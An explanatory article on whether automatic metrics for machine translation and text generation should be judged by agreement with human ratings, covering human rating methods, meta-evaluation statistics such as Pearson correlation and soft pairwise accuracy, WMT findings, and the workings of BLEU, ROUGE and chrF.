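# Do automatic metrics for translation and text generation have to agree with human judgement? The case for and against learned evaluation

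## What automatic metrics do and why they are checked against people

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of generated text without a human reading it. Researchers and companies run metrics on machine translations, summaries, answers and stories, mostly to find out which of two systems writes better or whether a change to one system helped. The best-known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and counts the words and phrases that a machine translation shares with a human one. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. The usual test of any metric is how closely its scores follow people's ratings of the same texts.

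Scoring text is harder than marking sums because there is no single right answer. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count how many correct English translations an ordinary sentence has. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, 24 words long on average, and built a network of interchangeable phrases for each. For a sentence that mentions a prime minister, an annotator could enter "premier", "PM" or "head of government". Each option can combine with the options elsewhere in the sentence, so the number of translations multiplies. In the combined networks, the median Arabic sentence had about 21 billion translations and the median Chinese sentence about 26 billion. Some of these are bad English, so the exact figures mean little, but any plausible correction would still leave more than one correct translation.

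Even these networks had gaps. When Dreyer and Marcu looked up translations that other people had made independently, the closest match in the network differed by 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences were minor, such as an optional "the" or a variant spelling. An open prompt, such as the first paragraph of a story, allows even more variation, because two good continuations can mean different things.

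Competent readers can judge translations, but they are slow and cost money. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used resampling to estimate how many professional ratings each translation system needs before a ranking of systems becomes stable. It found that 951 were needed for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) timed annotators using much the same rating method and found a typical pace of 49 seconds a paragraph. At that pace, 951 ratings would take roughly 13 hours and 3,720 would take roughly 50, for one system in one language pair. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks in which teams submit translation systems and metrics for comparison. Its 2025 metrics task involved around 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs, according to *Findings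 of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A yearly conference can just about pay for human evaluation on that scale, but the process is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to know within hours whether a change helped.

### References, segments and systems

Because there is no answer key, most metrics compare the machine's output with a reference, which is a translation or other text usually written by a person. For the 2025 task, professional translators wrote references from scratch in 14 of the 16 language pairs. WMT (2026) announced a cheaper kind for the following year, made by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. Either kind of reference is only one of billions of possible texts, and a perfectly good translation may share few words with it.

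A reference-free metric uses only the source and the output. In translation, this technique is also called quality estimation. Such a metric can run at the moment a user asks for a translation, when no reference exists.

Metrics work at two levels. At the segment level, they score one passage, which used to be a sentence and at WMT is now often a paragraph or more. At the system level, they score a whole system, usually by averaging its segment scores over a test set. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) defines the comparison of two systems as the average, over all source texts, of the score for system A's output minus the score for system B's output on the same text. A metric can score far more texts than people can read, which reduces the random error in this average but does not reduce any bias in the metric.

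A metric can succeed at one level and fail at the other. In the following invented example, people and a metric score two systems on three passages.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, system A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| People, system B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Metric, system A | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Metric, system B | 70 | 45 | 65 | 60 |

The metric's averages match the human averages exactly. On every single passage, though, it prefers the translation that people liked less.

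### How people rate a translation

The human scores in such a comparison come from one of a few rating methods, which differ in how much an annotator must write down. Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a machine translated as "I don't speak Spanish!"

In the simplest method, the direct score, an annotator reads the source and the translation and picks a number from 0 to 100. Lavie and colleagues give this one 25. WMT first experimented with five-point scales for meaning and fluency, then spent nine years asking people to rank translations against each other, and moved to direct scores in 2017. Bilingual speakers can give direct scores quickly and without special training. But the scores don't show what the annotator disliked, and they vary so much that organisers need many of them per system.

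Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which despite its name is a method for human annotators, asks for the errors and leaves the number to a formula. Freitag and colleagues argue that anyone who scores a translation has already noticed its faults, at least implicitly, so the annotator may as well list them. In their version a professional translator, with the whole document in view, marks up to five errors in a segment and gives each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error costs 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1, because they are easy to fix and do not change the meaning, while a comma missing from "Let's eat, grandma" counts as major. Purely subjective objections cost nothing, and a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors costs 25. An annotator might mark up the Italian example like this:

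| Marked words | Should be | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | We | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Spanish | Italian | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| ! | . | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The penalties add up to 10.1, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. (WMT usually writes the same penalties as negative numbers, so that higher is better.) An annotator who called "I" a minor error would arrive at 6.1. The weights are also a choice. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave a stable ranking of systems and still distinguished between them. That is a statistical reason, and it does not establish that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

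Error Span Annotation, or ESA, falls between the two. The annotator marks faulty words as minor or major errors without categorising them, then scores the translation from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The instructions used at WMT in 2025 describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Kocmi and colleagues, who designed ESA, prefer the annotator's score to a count of errors for two reasons. First, a count grows with the length of the text, so repeating a passage doubles the penalty even though the translation is no worse. Second, one mistake can lead to several marks. In one of their German examples, the machine translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a verb for entering data into a computer. That mistake also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the annotator marked two places, but still gave the sentence a fairly generous 70.

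Cost was the other motive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment costs up to about ten times as much as a direct score, partly because trained MQM annotators can charge double. ESA needs no such training, and it cut the typical annotation time from 49 seconds a paragraph to 34. WMT used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs in its 2025 metrics task and MQM for the other two.

The newest variant shows several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Contrastive ESA* with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, probably largely because the annotator has to read the source only once. Different annotators' scores were also closer to each other. WMT (2026) adopted the three-translation version for the ratings it would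 use to test that year's metrics.

### Five kinds of measure

String metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, count the words or characters that the output shares with a reference. Embedding-similarity metrics, such as BERTScore and YiSi-1, compare the vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network assigns to the words of the two texts, so "premier" can count as close to "prime minister". Trained metrics, such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX, are neural networks fine-tuned to predict human ratings. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade the text. Divergence measures, such as MAUVE, estimate how far the distribution of a collection of machine texts is from that of a collection of human texts, and don't score individual texts.

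All of these except the string metrics depend on a trained neural network, and "learned evaluation" refers to them collectively below. Only the trained metrics are designed to learn their scoring from human ratings. BERTScore, for example, uses a network trained on ordinary text without human ratings.

### The argument for agreement with people

Developers have many metrics to choose from and need a reason to trust one over another. The standard way to compare metrics is meta-evaluation, in which researchers collect human ratings for a set of outputs, run every metric on the same outputs, and see whose scores agree best with the ratings. WMT runs this as a yearly competition, and its organisers call the human ratings the "gold standard". Gao and colleagues describe the underlying idea as treating automatic evaluation as a proxy for human evaluation. If a metric is such a proxy, it is better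 the more closely it agrees with human ratings.

The argument from "people are the standard" to "use the metric that agrees with them most" needs four premises.

1. The aim is text that readers judge good, one text at a time.
2. The ratings that researchers collect measure whether a text meets that aim.
3. One number can summarise how well a metric agrees with the ratings.
4. A metric that agreed with people about past systems will agree with them about new ones.

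Premises 1 and 2 make the ratings the right target. Premise 3 allows the organisers of a comparison to rank the metrics and name a winner. Premise 4 lets a developer use the winner on outputs that nobody has rated, the only outputs for which anyone needs a metric. Together, the four premises support the conclusion that developers should use the metric that agrees most with the ratings.

Judging metrics by their agreement with human ratings also favours building them from such ratings. Developers take a large set of ratings and adjust a neural network until its scores come close to them. COMET-22, one of the standard trained metrics, was built this way from ratings that included those WMT had collected from 2017 to 2019. Trained metrics are optimised directly for agreement with people, whereas a string metric can agree with them only as far as shared words happen to go along with quality.

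This conclusion makes agreement with human ratings decisive, so it rules out a metric that agrees less but detects something the ratings miss. Each of the premises behind it can be disputed.

Premise 1 is false if users want a quality that no single text can show, such as variety across outputs. A system that wrote the same excellent story every time would still get excellent ratings. Premise 2 is false if raters overlook errors, or if the scores depend more on who the raters are than on what they read. Premise 3 is false if the best metric for ranking systems is poor at ranking passages, as in the invented table above, because the order of the metrics then depends on what is being ranked. Premise 4 is false if new systems make kinds of mistakes that the old ones did not, or if developers design their systems to score well on the metric.

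WMT's organisers published an early ranking of translation systems by automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and warned that it might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system produces several candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric, often a reference-free one, scores highest, so its output has already been selected for scoring well on a similar metric. The official ranking was to come from human evaluation. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, add that metrics are less accurate on the best current models, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

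## How agreement between a metric and human raters is calculated

Premise 3 is that one number can summarise how well a metric agrees with human ratings. There are several such numbers, and on the same data one can show near-perfect agreement while another shows less agreement than chance. WMT has changed its main system-level statistic three times since it began comparing metrics in 2007, from Spearman correlation to Pearson in 2014, to pairwise accuracy in 2021 and to soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trace this history in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* and observe that some changes brought back problems that earlier ones had solved.

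### Four statistics on the same scores

In this invented example, people and a metric each score five translation systems.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 30 |
| Metric | 43 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 10 |

Human raters score A to D in ascending order, with small gaps between the scores. The metric ranks these four in the opposite order. Both the raters and the metric score E far below the rest.

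Pearson correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight line when plotted against each other. If h is a system's human score, m its metric score, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all systems, then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.99. System E is 33.2 points below the human average and 25.2 below the metric's, so it adds 837 to the numerator. The other four systems are above both averages, so each adds about 50, even though the metric ranks them in the reverse of the human order. Without E, the averages fall in the middle of the remaining four and the correlation becomes −1.

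Pearson correlation ignores the units of the two scores, so it can compare a metric that runs from 0 to 1 with human ratings from 0 to 100. But it misses agreement that does not follow a straight line. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) constructed a metric that ranked every item correctly, but its scores followed a curve when plotted against the human scores. Its Pearson correlation was much lower than that of a noisy metric whose scores rose roughly in a line.

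Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. In the example the differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, their squares add up to 20, and ρ is 0. Ranks leave out the distances between systems, so swapping two near-equal neighbours costs as much as swapping two neighbours that are far apart.

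Kendall correlation looks at pairs. It takes every pair of systems and counts those that the metric puts in the same order as people (C, for concordant) and those that it puts in the opposite order (D, for discordant). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, C / (C + D), calculated from the same counts. τ is twice this accuracy minus 1, so the two contain the same information. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy because people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. Like Spearman correlation, it does not depend on how far apart the two systems are. In the example, the metric orders only four of the ten pairs correctly, the ones involving E.

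| | All five systems | Without system E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | −1 |
| Spearman | 0 | −1 |
| Kendall | −0.2 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 40% | 0% |

This metric's usefulness depends on the task. It would reliably identify a broken system such as E, but a developer who used it to choose among A, B, C and D would choose the worst of the four.

### Outlier systems at WMT

Systems like E also appear in real test sets. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the metrics that WMT had compared in 2019, when Pearson correlation was still the official statistic, and found at least one outlier system in 12 of the 18 language pairs.

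Their test for outliers uses only the human scores. It takes the median score, measures each system's distance from it, and multiplies the median of those distances by 1.483 to get a typical spread. A system more than 2.5 spreads from the median is an outlier. In the example above, the median is 71 and the median distance is 1, so E is almost 28 spreads away. The usual method, which counts standard deviations from the mean, would put E only about two away, because E lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

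Mathur and colleagues then recalculated each Pearson correlation without the outliers. Some of the larger changes are shown below. ESIM is an early trained metric, and YiSi-2 is a reference-free version of YiSi-1.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
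| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, BLEU correlated with human scores nearly as well as the neural metrics did, but only when the two outliers among the 22 systems were included. YiSi-2 also correlated fairly well with the outliers included, but its scores for the other 20 systems had no relation to the human scores. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a very poor system, and that one error produced a strong negative correlation. Outliers do not always affect the result this much. For Lithuanian to English, the leading metrics correlated highly with human scores whether or not outliers were included.

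Removing outliers can hide a metric's errors. In the Gujarati row, most metrics scored the outlier system too high, and the correlation rises once that system is removed. Mathur and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to report only the correlation without outliers.

Mathur and colleagues also found that Pearson correlation is very unstable over a handful of systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four, although the two groups share three of their four systems. WMT's organisers had reported in 2019 that correlations dropped among the best systems, and many readers took this to mean that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to establish that with this method. Systems of similar quality are hard to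 rank, whether they are good or bad, and the human ranking may itself be partly due to chance.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

An outlier such as E has a limited effect on pairwise accuracy because it can affect only the pairs it belongs to. But pairwise accuracy treats a human preference that could be due to chance the same as a clear one. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to account for this uncertainty.

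SPA needs a p-value for each pair of systems, which it gets from a permutation test. For each source text, the test randomly either swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone, and then recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. After 1,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the shuffled difference was at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means that the scores cannot separate the two. The test runs once on the human scores, giving pʰ, and once on the metric's, giving pᵐ. Then

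SPA = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

Some invented p-values show how this differs from plain pairwise accuracy.

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the metric favors the system that human raters prefer but barely separates the two, so it loses some credit. In the second, the metric separates the systems clearly, but raters see hardly any difference. In the third, the metric and the raters favor different systems, but only slightly, so SPA counts this as near agreement.

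SPA also separates metrics better. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values, and good metrics all score in the upper part of that range. For English to German in 2022, 21 metrics shared 11 different scores, including a five-way tie. With SPA, each metric had its own score, and 163 differences between metrics were statistically significant, compared with 108 with pairwise accuracy. SPA was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that the choice between the two statistics hardly changed the metrics' scores, although SPA sorted the metrics into 20 significance groups and pairwise accuracy into 10.

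Because a p-value cannot go below 0, SPA still treats a large difference and a huge one the same once both are statistically certain. SPA also depends on the number of ratings, because a small difference that could plausibly be chance over 100 passages can become near certain over 2,000. Finally, the permutation test assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores. BLEU and chrF normally combine their counts over the whole test set instead, so SPA evaluates a slightly altered version of them.

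### Grouping passages by source

If 15 systems each translate 1,000 sources, they produce 15,000 translations, and researchers can calculate a segment-level correlation over them in three ways. They can pool all 15,000, calculate a correlation for each system's 1,000 translations and average the 15 results, or calculate a correlation for the 15 translations of each source and average the 1,000 results. WMT pooled all the translations in 2021 and 2023 and tried all three methods in 2022.

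Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) argue for the third method, grouping by source, in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. The other two methods compare translations of different texts, and some texts are harder to translate than others. If texts with many names tend to be translated badly, a metric could lower its score for every name it finds and correlate with human ratings without detecting any errors. This would not work among translations of the same source, because they should all contain the same names.

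To find out how much this matters, Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics that lack information any real evaluation needs. The first is given only the source text, the second only the reference, and the third only the translation. They trained all three on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2022 and entered them in the 2023 comparison. The table gives their ranks by segment-level Pearson correlation for Chinese to English, along with the ranks of two real metrics, COMET and GEMBA-MQM (an LLM judge that uses GPT-4). Metrics that do not differ significantly share a rank.

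| | All translations pooled | Grouped by system | Grouped by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |

With all translations pooled, a source-only sentinel, a program that never saw the translations, outranked both COMET and GEMBA-MQM. It could only have learned which kinds of source text tend to get low ratings. When translations are compared only with others of the same source, the sentinel drops to the bottom rank because it gives them all the same score, and GEMBA-MQM moves to the top. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GEMBA-MQM does so because it wasn't fine-tuned on human ratings and so was less likely to have picked up such shortcuts. The few metrics that beat the sentinel in the pooled ranking were large trained ones, which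 may have learned the same patterns along with real signs of quality.

The translation-only sentinel is a milder case, because a reader can judge grammar and style without the source. The sentinel cannot check whether a translation keeps the source's meaning, yet Perrella and colleagues found it in the upper half of WMT's overall segment-level ranking for 2023, just above COMET.

Grouping by source does not test whether a metric can tell a good translation of one text from a bad translation of another. A company needs that ability if it wants to send only the weakest translations to a human editor. Pooling does test it, but also rewards metrics for guessing quality from the source. WMT now groups by source and includes sentinels among its baselines, so that a high-ranking sentinel would reveal a fault in the comparison.

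### Ties

Segment-level comparisons must also account for ties. In WMT's 2022 English–German ratings, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source had equal MQM scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Metric-X, a trained metric that outputs decimals, gave equal scores to 0.7% of the pairs, while a GPT-4 judge that tends to give round numbers did so for 70%.

Older versions of Kendall correlation gave no credit for recognising a tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which people assign six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 penalty points. One metric assigns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to swap the last two. Another assigns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the four translations that people rated equally. Three of the formulas that WMT had used gave the second metric a perfect score and the first 0.78.

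Some of these formulas could also be manipulated. If a metric gave every translation of a source the same score, the correlation for that source was undefined and WMT left it out of the average. A developer could therefore improve a metric's result by making it return ties on difficult sources. Something similar happened by accident in 2022, when a metric called MaTESe scored slightly above Metric-X. MaTESe's average covered only 773 sources, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sources they shared, Metric-X scored higher.

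Deutsch and colleagues proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer:

accuracy = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

As before, C and D are the numbers of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order and in opposite orders. Tₕ is the number of pairs that only the raters tie, Tₘ the number that only the metric ties, and Tₕₘ the number that both tie. The example with six translations has 15 pairs. The metric with one mistake agrees with the raters on 14 of them (93%), and the one that gives different scores to translations that the raters tied agrees on 9 (60%).

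A metric that outputs long decimals would almost never give two translations the same score, so it would be marked wrong on nearly every pair that humans tied. Tie calibration therefore treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold. It tries every candidate threshold for each metric and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The choice of formula greatly affected the rank of the GPT-4 judge, which came 1st of 18 under one Kendall formula, 15th under another, and 6th under calibrated accuracy.

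The procedure picks the threshold on the same data it uses to rank the metrics. Perrella and colleagues object that this favours metrics with continuous scores. Deutsch and colleagues defend it as the fairest comparison available, but they found that thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another. For Chinese to English, the best threshold for 2021 did not suit 2022, perhaps because 23% of the human scores tied in the first year and 41% in the second. A developer with new, unrated translations cannot choose the ideal threshold, so the published accuracy is somewhat higher than they should expect.

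Calibrated accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the English–German data, a "metric" that declares every pair a tie gets 53.4%, while the best real metric got 60.5%. The statistic also ignores the size of a difference, so confusing a perfect translation with a garbled one counts the same as confusing it with one that has a misplaced comma. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the differences between translations of the same source, which gives large differences more weight. Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so the paper uses the sentinels as a check, on the assumption that a sound statistic should rank them low.

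### How the choice of systems favours meaning or fluency

A metric's result also depends on how the translation systems in the test differ. Translation has two broad qualities: adequacy, or how well the output conveys the meaning of the source, and fluency, or how grammatical and natural it is. Suppose three systems have average adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 2, 1.5 and 1, for totals of 3, 4.5 and 6. A metric that detects only adequacy errors ranks all three pairs correctly, and one that detects only fluency errors gets all three wrong. Swapping the two sets of penalties reverses these results.

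Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that WMT's data resemble the first case. They divided MQM errors into adequacy and fluency errors and scored the systems on each, using five datasets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The systems differed more in adequacy, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12 for fluency. As a result, ranking by adequacy alone agreed with the full human ranking on 96% of pairs, while ranking by fluency alone agreed on 76%.

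The larger variance has two possible causes. Annotators may consider errors of meaning more serious, in which case the tilt reflects what people want. Or the systems in the test may have been similar in fluency because of which ones happened to be included. Shayegh and colleagues found evidence of the second effect in every dataset. To reduce it, they built artificial systems by mixing the outputs of real ones.

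Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, keep the real systems and give them unequal weights instead. They define a balance parameter,

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where both variances are taken over the systems' scores. At 1, the systems differ only in adequacy, and at 0 only in fluency. The three invented systems above have a β of 0.94, or 0.06 after the exchange. The variances that Shayegh and colleagues report imply a β of about 0.9 for Chinese to English in 2023 and about 0.7 for English to German in 2024. To reach a different β, an algorithm looks for the set of weights that does so while staying as close to equal as possible. Each pair of systems then counts towards SPA in proportion to the product of its two weights.

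Shayegh and Kazemi used this to compare versions of the trained metrics MetricX and xCOMET. In the 2023 Chinese–English data, the ranking of the metrics changed repeatedly as β varied, even though the weights stayed close to equal. In the 2024 English–German data, the ranking hardly changed. They chose these two datasets to illustrate both possibilities, so the contrast does not indicate how often rankings change.

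The parameter β has no correct value, because nobody knows how translation systems in general are distributed. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more natural, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the metrics that give their preferred translations higher scores rank highest. A publisher of technical manuals and a publisher of novels could then rank the same metrics differently. The method cannot add variety that the data lack, and it could shift the balance very little in the Japanese–Chinese data for 2024. A given β also means different things in different datasets.

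Fixing β does not make the rankings stable either. Shayegh and Kazemi found that removing systems at random still changed the order of the metrics, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency was not the main cause. Tuning also affects the results. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned to a metric, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770.

### What a reported correlation must state

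Premise 3 therefore holds only for a particular purpose and a particular set of systems. To interpret a reported correlation, readers need to know which statistic was used and whether it applies to systems or segments. For segments, they also need to know how the segments were grouped and how ties were treated. They need to know how many systems took part, which ones, whether any were outliers, and what the result is with and without those outliers. They need the same detail about the human ratings, including the rating method and the number of ratings. The name of a metric can also be ambiguous. In Mathur and colleagues' English–German data, removing the outliers lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 for one implementation of BLEU and from 0.92 to 0.42 for another.

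A reader also needs to know what counts as a low or a high score. A constant metric or a sentinel provides the lower reference point. For the upper one, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an estimate of the best achievable pairwise accuracy, because human ratings contain random error and even a perfect metric would, on average, disagree with some of them. Mathur and colleagues recommend adding a scatter plot of metric scores against human scores, because very different patterns of error can produce the same correlation. A team that plans to combine a metric with some human ratings also needs to know what share of the annotation the metric saves, and Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by this share.

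The claim "BLEU correlates 0.97 with human judgement" meets almost none of these requirements. A more useful version would be "Over 22 English–German systems at WMT 2019, the Pearson correlation between sacreBLEU and average direct assessment scores was 0.97, or 0.81 without two outliers."

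## BLEU and ROUGE: counting words shared with a reference

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002, and it soon became the standard measure of progress in machine translation. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that conference papers routinely treated a higher BLEU score as better translation without showing any translations. ROUGE, a related metric for summaries, was introduced in 2004. Both metrics are simple enough to calculate by hand.

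### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the committee" is a 2-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates a precision:

pₙ = n-grams in the output that match the reference / all n-grams in the output

BLEU clips the matches for each n-gram, counting no more than the number of times it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers p₁ to 2/7.

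Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could leave out every word it was unsure of. The obvious remedy is recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. But BLEU allows several references for each sentence, and no good translation contains the synonyms from all of them. Papineni and colleagues therefore added a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference (the one closest in length, if there are several), then

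BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

The final score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches, n-grams and lengths of all the passages before dividing.

### ROUGE and chrF

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed a family of metrics for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a US government-sponsored comparison of summarisation systems. He estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the conference's scale would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N is a recall, because a summary should cover the important content:

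ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that match the output / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If this series has L words, the reference m and the output k, then recall is R = L/m, precision is P = L/k, and

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

In ROUGE-L, the parameter β sets the weight of recall. DUC set it so high that only recall counted. Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L over ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L (with β = 1) gives 0.75 to the sentence in the right order and 0.5 to the reversed one.

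The string metric chrF applies the same idea to characters. It calculates precision and recall for character sequences of one to six letters, usually ignoring spaces, and averages each over the six lengths to get P and R. With the usual β of 2,

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

chrF gives partial credit for different forms of a word. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, give the example of the Hausa word "littafi" (book) and its plural "littattafai". BLEU treats these as two unrelated words, while chrF counts the letters they share.

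### A correct paraphrase and an incorrect near-copy

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday". One system writes "On Friday the committee turned down the proposal", which is correct. Another writes "The committee accepted the proposal on Friday", which reverses the decision. The table gives their scores, computed on lowercased text without smoothing, using recall for ROUGE.

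| | "… turned down the proposal" | "… accepted the proposal …" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words (p₁) | 6 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| Matching pairs (p₂) | 3 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Matching triples (p₃) | 0 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Matching runs of four (p₄) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| **BLEU** | **0** | **0.49** |
| ROUGE-1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 4/7 = 0.57 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
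| chrF | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The incorrect sentence scores higher on every metric except ROUGE-1, where the two tie. Each formula counts "rejected" as just one word (or eight letters), so a mistake that reverses the meaning lowers the score little more than a wrong preposition would. The correct sentence loses more because it moves "on Friday" to the front and replaces one verb with two words, which breaks up most of the longer matches.

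The score of 0 exaggerates the problem. The sentence shares no run of three or four words with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Most software smooths such cases. The default method in sacreBLEU, a widely used implementation, replaces the two zeros with 1/12 and 1/20, which raises the score to 0.19, still far below 0.49. In a whole test set, other passages would contain matches of three and four words. If all the systems in a comparison paraphrase about equally often, they lose matches at about the same rate, and BLEU can still rank them correctly even though it scores individual sentences inaccurately.

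The brevity penalty is also a weak substitute for recall. Every sequence of one to four words in the fragment "The proposal on Friday" appears in the reference, so only the penalty lowers its score. With c = 4 and r = 7, the fragment scores 0.47, almost as high as the full sentence with the wrong verb, although it mentions neither the committee nor its decision.

Callison-Burch and colleagues counted how many texts can get the same BLEU score. Wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching pair, one can cut the output there and reorder the pieces without losing a match. An output of k words with b matching pairs therefore has at least (k − b)! arrangements that score no worse. The sentence with "accepted" has at least 3! = 6, including "Accepted the proposal on Friday the committee". Replacing "accepted" with "banana" would not change the score either. One real 18-word translation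 had 40,320 such arrangements, and some longer ones had more than 10⁷³. The number of arrangements falls as an output gets closer to the reference.

These counts show that texts of very different quality can have the same BLEU score, so BLEU's agreement with human judgement depends on the kinds of text the systems produce. They don't show that BLEU misranks real systems, because no translation system shuffles its output at random.

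### Ranking translation systems

In the original BLEU study, Papineni and colleagues compared five sets of English translations from Chinese, three by machines and two by people. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 for raters who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual raters. But five data points are few, and a wide gap between human and machine translations can produce a high Pearson correlation on its own, as the outliers at WMT 2019 did.

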